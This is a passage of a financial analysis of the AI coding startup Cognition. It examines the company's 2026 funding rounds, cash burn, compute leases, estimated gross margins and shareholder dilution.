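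Large AI companies were also buying smaller coding businesses. OpenAI said in June that it would acquire Ona, whose technology runs coding agents in the cloud. In August, according to PYMNTS, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire staff from Mechanize, a coding agent startup, and license its technology. The deal would resemble Google's earlier one for Windsurf's founders. These transactions show strong demand for people and tools in this field, which makes investing in a coding startup less risky. But this applies much less to a company priced at $78 billion, because very few buyers could afford it.

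The Bank of England was much less comfortable with AI prices. It had warned in late 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched, and it repeated the warning in November 2026, shortly before Cognition announced its round. It was also concerned about how much AI investment relied on debt, since the largest cloud companies had been borrowing heavily through bonds.

The Bank's warning was mainly about debt and listed shares, and wasn't a judgement on Cognition. If Cognition's value collapsed, the funds that bought its shares would bear the direct losses from these rounds. Lenders would be much more exposed to a collapse among the companies that borrow to build data centres.

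Still, high stock prices helped raise the valuations of coding startups. SpaceX could buy Cursor for 3% of its shares because investors valued SpaceX at about $2 trillion. At half that valuation, the purchase would have taken 6%, and Musk might have preferred to pay the $10 billion and walk away. Cognition's investors would then have had no $60 billion sale to point to. A large fall in AI shares would also make it harder for them to sell their stakes, whether to another company or through a public offering, even if Cognition's revenue kept growing.

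## Why would Cognition want more money weeks after raising $2 billion?

Cognition probably wanted the December round to pay for large computing contracts, and because investors were offering $3 billion for less than 4% of the company. It almost certainly didn't need the money to stay in business. At the cash burn reported in the press, September's $2 billion would have lasted about two and a half years.

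Dina reported that Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of AI spending, asked on X in November, "Why does this company need $5bn". He probably got $5 billion by adding the $2 billion or more then under discussion to the $3 billion Cognition had already raised in 2026. By December the year's total was over $6 billion. Cognition doesn't seem to have answered Zitron directly, so we have to infer an answer from its spending and plans.

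### Where the cash goes

The largest known cost is computing. According to Exame, The Information reported in August that Cognition rents a cluster of Nvidia servers for hundreds of millions of dollars a year and could burn up to $800 million in 2026. Channel Insider's *Cognition Hits $48B Valuation as Demand for Devin Surges* (2026) gives the projection as "about $800 million" and attributes much of it to the leases. If $800 million is a ceiling, as Exame's wording implies, the actual burn may be somewhat lower.

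Cognition's growth path implies revenue of roughly $700 million for calendar 2026. If it also burns $800 million, it would spend about $1.5 billion, or more than $2 for every dollar of sales. The estimate is rough, partly because advance payments from customers reduce the burn without adding to that year's revenue.

If the Nvidia servers run Devin for customers, the bill will grow with sales, but Cognition has more choice about how much to spend if they train its own models. Cognition wrote in May that it had started building out a training programme earlier in the year. It released SWE-1.7 in July and SWE-2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, in September, according to Sacra's *Cognition*. Sacra also notes that Cognition served an earlier model, SWE-1.5, to customers on hardware from Cerebras, a competitor of Nvidia. So training probably accounts for a good part of the Nvidia lease, but the split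 isn't public.

Cognition also pays Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models, but the total is unknown. The head of Cognition's Japanese subsidiary told the Japanese technology site @IT that the number of research and development engineers doubled between November 2025 and August 2026. That subsidiary opened in April, and Cognition has added offices in several other countries. Even if the company employed 500 people at an average cost of $400,000 a year, staff would cost $200 million a year, about an eighth of the estimated spending.

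Spending on acquisitions is harder to estimate. The Tech Portal's *AI coding startup Cognition secures $1Bn in funding at $26Bn valuation* (2026) listed acquisitions among the planned uses of May's money. In late October, Cognition bought Corridor, a startup that secures software written with AI, according to ChannelNews, which gave no price. Cognition may not have paid much cash, because a highly valued company can pay in shares. At a $48 billion valuation, a $200 million purchase made entirely in shares would take about 0.4% of the company and no cash.

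Cognition has also promised some customers a partial refund. Under its AI Productivity Guarantee, it estimates the dollar value of the engineer-hours Devin saved. If that is less than the customer spent over the year, Cognition gives back up to $10 million in credits, according to rokosbas' *Devin Bills By The Hour*. The guarantee is unlikely to cost Cognition much, because it does the estimating itself and pays only for the computing behind some future usage.

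### How long would the money last?

If the burn stays at $800 million a year, the arithmetic is simple:

- September's money alone: $2bn ÷ $0.8bn = 2.5 years
- Burn between the May and December rounds: 190 ÷ 365 × $0.8bn = $0.4bn
- Cash after the December round: $1bn + $2bn + $3bn − $0.4bn = $5.6bn
- Time that cash would last: $5.6bn ÷ $0.8bn = 7 years

The $5.6 billion doesn't account for the cash Cognition had before May or any cash it has spent on acquisitions. The burn also looks less alarming relative to growth. Between May and December, Cognition added over $900 million of run-rate revenue while burning perhaps $400 million, or about 46 cents for each added dollar of annual sales. That spending is worthwhile if customers stay for a few years and pay much more than they cost to serve.

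But Cognition's cash burn is unlikely to stay flat when its revenue nearly tripled in six months. If the burn doubled every year, September's $2 billion would last one year and nine months. The $5.6 billion would last just over two years if the burn started at $1.6 billion in 2027.

A large computing contract could use up cash much faster. In September, The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* described a rush of startups raising money to deal with a shortage of AI infrastructure. One of them, the maker of the AI assistant Instinct, was in talks to raise $1 billion. Suppose Cognition reserved servers for three years at $1 billion a year and had to pay a quarter of the total in advance. It would pay $750 million on signing, nearly a year of its current cash burn, and would owe another $2.25 billion regardless of demand.

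A supplier asked to reserve that much hardware would want evidence that Cognition can pay. A $3 billion commitment looks risky if Cognition has $2 billion in the bank and a burn of $800 million, but fairly safe if it has $5.6 billion. Cognition may therefore need a large bank balance to get the servers, even if it spends the money slowly.

Slower sales would also make the $2 billion run out sooner. Large companies are capping how much AI their employees use and sending only the hardest requests to expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. Cognition now sells tools for this, which give more of the budget to engineers who use Devin efficiently. If customers cut their usage, the fees Cognition pays for models would fall with its revenue, but its server lease payments would not.

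### Does growth use up cash or produce it?

The answer depends on gross margin. Suppose Cognition sells a dollar of Devin usage. If the models and servers behind it cost $1.20, Cognition loses 20 cents, and selling more increases the loss. If they cost 40 cents, it keeps 60 cents to pay for staff and training. At run-rate revenue of $1.4 billion, Cognition would lose $280 million a year before salaries in the first case and keep $840 million in the second.

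A supplier's prices can account for much of this difference. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) breaks down the cost of a typical task on FrontierCode, the company's own benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 writes only about 21,000 tokens in such a task but rereads about 3 million, including the customer's code and its own earlier steps. Anthropic charges a quarter of its standard rereading price for Fable 5.1, so the task costs $2.68 instead of $4.99.

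If Cognition charged $4 for this task, it would lose 99 cents at the standard price (a −25% margin) and make $1.32 at the lower one (33%), without any change to Devin. Fusion, which gives routine steps to a cheaper model, cuts the cost to $1.43, which would raise the margin to 64%. The $4 is made up, and these costs may leave out the virtual machine, but real margins must be about as sensitive to Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices.

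Cognition doesn't publish its gross margin, and Sacra's profile of the company doesn't estimate one. Gross margins at other AI companies have varied widely. The figures below for Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility*, a blog post that relays other people's numbers. Those for Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, come from OnlyCFO.

| Company | Period | Gross margin |
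|---|---|---|
| Cursor | mid-2025 | −30% |
| Harvey | June 2026 | −50% |
| Harvey | within a quarter | positive |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 33% |
| Anthropic | 2024 | −94% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% |

Salesforce, a conventional software company, has a gross margin of 78%, according to Tech Trenches. Cursor and Harvey are the closest comparisons for Cognition, because they also built products on other companies' models. The investment firm Foundamental calculated that Cursor was paying Anthropic $650 million a year on $500 million of revenue. Cursor's and Harvey's margins improved after they trained their own models from Moonshot's open-weight ones, as Cognition does.

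Cognition also has some protection that Harvey lacked. Harvey mostly charged a flat price per user, so when lawyers used the product more, its costs rose but its revenue didn't. Cognition's large customers pay for the work Devin does. Its smaller customers are probably less profitable, since they can buy extra usage at the model developer's own price. Cognition says that since late September, individuals have also been able to use their ChatGPT subscription to pay for OpenAI's models inside Devin. Cognition then doesn't have to pay for those models, but it also gives up the revenue.

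I guess that Cognition's margin is positive but well below Salesforce's, though the burn figure can't confirm it. At a 40% margin, Cognition would spend about $420 million of its estimated $1.5 billion on serving customers and $1.1 billion on everything else. At −30%, it would spend $910 million on customers and $590 million on everything else. Both are possible for a company with an expensive training cluster.

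In December Cognition wrote that it had made all Devin sessions "up to 40% more cost-efficient" since the September round. The announcement doesn't define cost-efficiency. If it means 40% more work per dollar, the cost of a given task fell by only 29%. "Up to" also means that 40% is the best case, and the average could be much lower.

It is also unclear whether the saving is in what customers pay, what Cognition pays, or both. Revenue per merged pull request fell by about a fifth over the same period, so Cognition's margin on that work improved only if its cost per pull request fell by more than a fifth.

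Some of the improvement probably came from suppliers' cheaper models. In late September, Cognition found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched its predecessor's FrontierCode score at about half the cost per task. OnlyCFO argues that falling model prices are a bad excuse for low margins, because customers can buy the same cheaper models directly.

### Reasons to raise money before running out

The simplest reason is that a higher share price let Cognition raise money by giving up less of the company. Raising $3 billion in December reduced existing owners' combined stake by 3.8%, whereas it would have reduced it by about 5.9% at September's share price.

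However, Cognition might have given up even less of the company by waiting. If revenue had kept growing 17% a month for another six months and investors had kept paying the same multiple, Cognition would have been worth about $200 billion, and it could have raised $3 billion by selling only 1.5% of the company. A company that was certain of its growth and had no use for the cash would have waited. Cognition's managers therefore either expected to spend heavily soon or weren't sure the offers would last, either of which would be reasonable.

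If Ed Zitron is right about AI funding, a company that burns cash, like Cognition, should raise as much as it can while investors are still willing. He told IT Brew, in *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, that AI coding platforms "all lose money". In *Running Dry*, Zitron (2026) later argued that AI startups depend on venture capital that is getting scarce. His main example was OpenAI, which had hoped to raise $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but got $11 billion at $1.25 trillion in the last week of October, just as Business Insider was reporting the offers to Cognition.

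He may have been too pessimistic about the supply of money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering on 19 November, according to the Associated Press. But even a modest chance that funding would dry up could justify Cognition giving up another 2% of the company to have several more years of cash.

The need for computing capacity is probably the best specific reason. According to Exame, investors told TechCrunch that Cursor had sold itself to SpaceX largely because it lacked computing capacity. It isn't clear whether Cognition will face the same shortage. If it does, it will need either a lot of cash or a partner with spare servers.

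SpaceX could be that partner. In August, Cognition was reportedly discussing using SpaceX's computing capacity, as Stanciuc relayed, but it announced no such deal with its December round. Renting from SpaceX would give Cognition servers without having to sell the company. But SpaceX now owns Cursor, so Cognition would depend on a competitor for hardware, as it already does for models. More cash lets Cognition rent from someone else, or at least negotiate with SpaceX from a stronger position.

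This also explains Wu's remark in May, reported in Exame's *Devin já escreve mais de 90% do código interno da Cognition* (2026), that new funding would keep Cognition independent. Nothing suggests that Cognition was close to running out of money, so the remark makes much more sense if the danger is that the company would have to sell itself for lack of servers, as Cursor reportedly did.

Cognition's official reasons for raising more money are weaker. It wrote that the December money would go towards AI that works as a team of coworkers, such as Devin Bots, and towards securing software. It released Devin Security 2.0 in late October and is hiring for security, but 200 more security engineers at $500,000 each would cost only $100 million a year. Bots could cost far more, since they work on a customer's software continuously and every step uses a model. These plans need billions of dollars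 only if most of the money goes on computing.

### What existing owners gave up

Each of the three 2026 rounds cost existing owners about 4% of the company. To combine them, we multiply the fractions that owners kept:

- May: 25 ÷ 26 = 96.2%
- September: 46 ÷ 48 = 95.8%
- December: 75 ÷ 78 = 96.2%
- All three: 0.962 × 0.958 × 0.962 = 88.6%

The combined dilution is about 11.4%, so a founder with 10% of Cognition before the May round would have 8.86% after December, or slightly less after new share grants to employees. At the headline prices, the value of that stake would have risen from $2.5 billion to $6.9 billion. Raising the money in stages reduced the dilution. If Cognition had sold $6 billion of shares in May at the same $25 billion pre-money valuation, the new investors would have taken 19.4% of the company.

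The high valuation could hurt Cognition later, though. Suppose growth slows and the company has to raise another $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. The share price would fall by 49%, and the new investors would get 7.0% of the company instead of the 3.7% they would get at December's price.

Preferred shares also commonly come with some protection against a lower round, which lets their holders convert into more common shares. In the usual version, the price at which they convert falls according to the size of the new round as well as its price. If we count shares in billions of dollars at December's price, the calculation for the December investors is:

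- Existing shares: 78
- Shares that $3 billion would buy at the old price: 3
- Shares that it buys at the new price: 3 ÷ (40 ÷ 78) = 5.85
- New conversion price: (78 + 3) ÷ (78 + 5.85) = 96.6% of the old one

The December investors would get about 3.5% more shares, which hardly matters to anyone else. A harsher version, called a full ratchet, resets their conversion price to the new share price and would give them almost twice as many shares. That would mainly dilute founders and employees. Cognition hasn't published which version its investors have, if any.

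The damage to hiring could be worse than the dilution. A stock option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth little if the shares fall below that price. Engineers who joined near the peak might leave for Anthropic or OpenAI, and Cognition would have to give the others new options, which would dilute shareholders again. Large customers might also hesitate to depend on a supplier whose valuation had just halved.

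Cognition's valuation could fall even if its sales grow quickly, because investors may value it at a lower multiple of revenue. But it would only have to accept a lower price if it needed money. The December round made a later fall in valuation more likely by setting such a high price, but it also gave Cognition enough cash to go several years without raising more, as long as it doesn't commit most of that cash to servers first.
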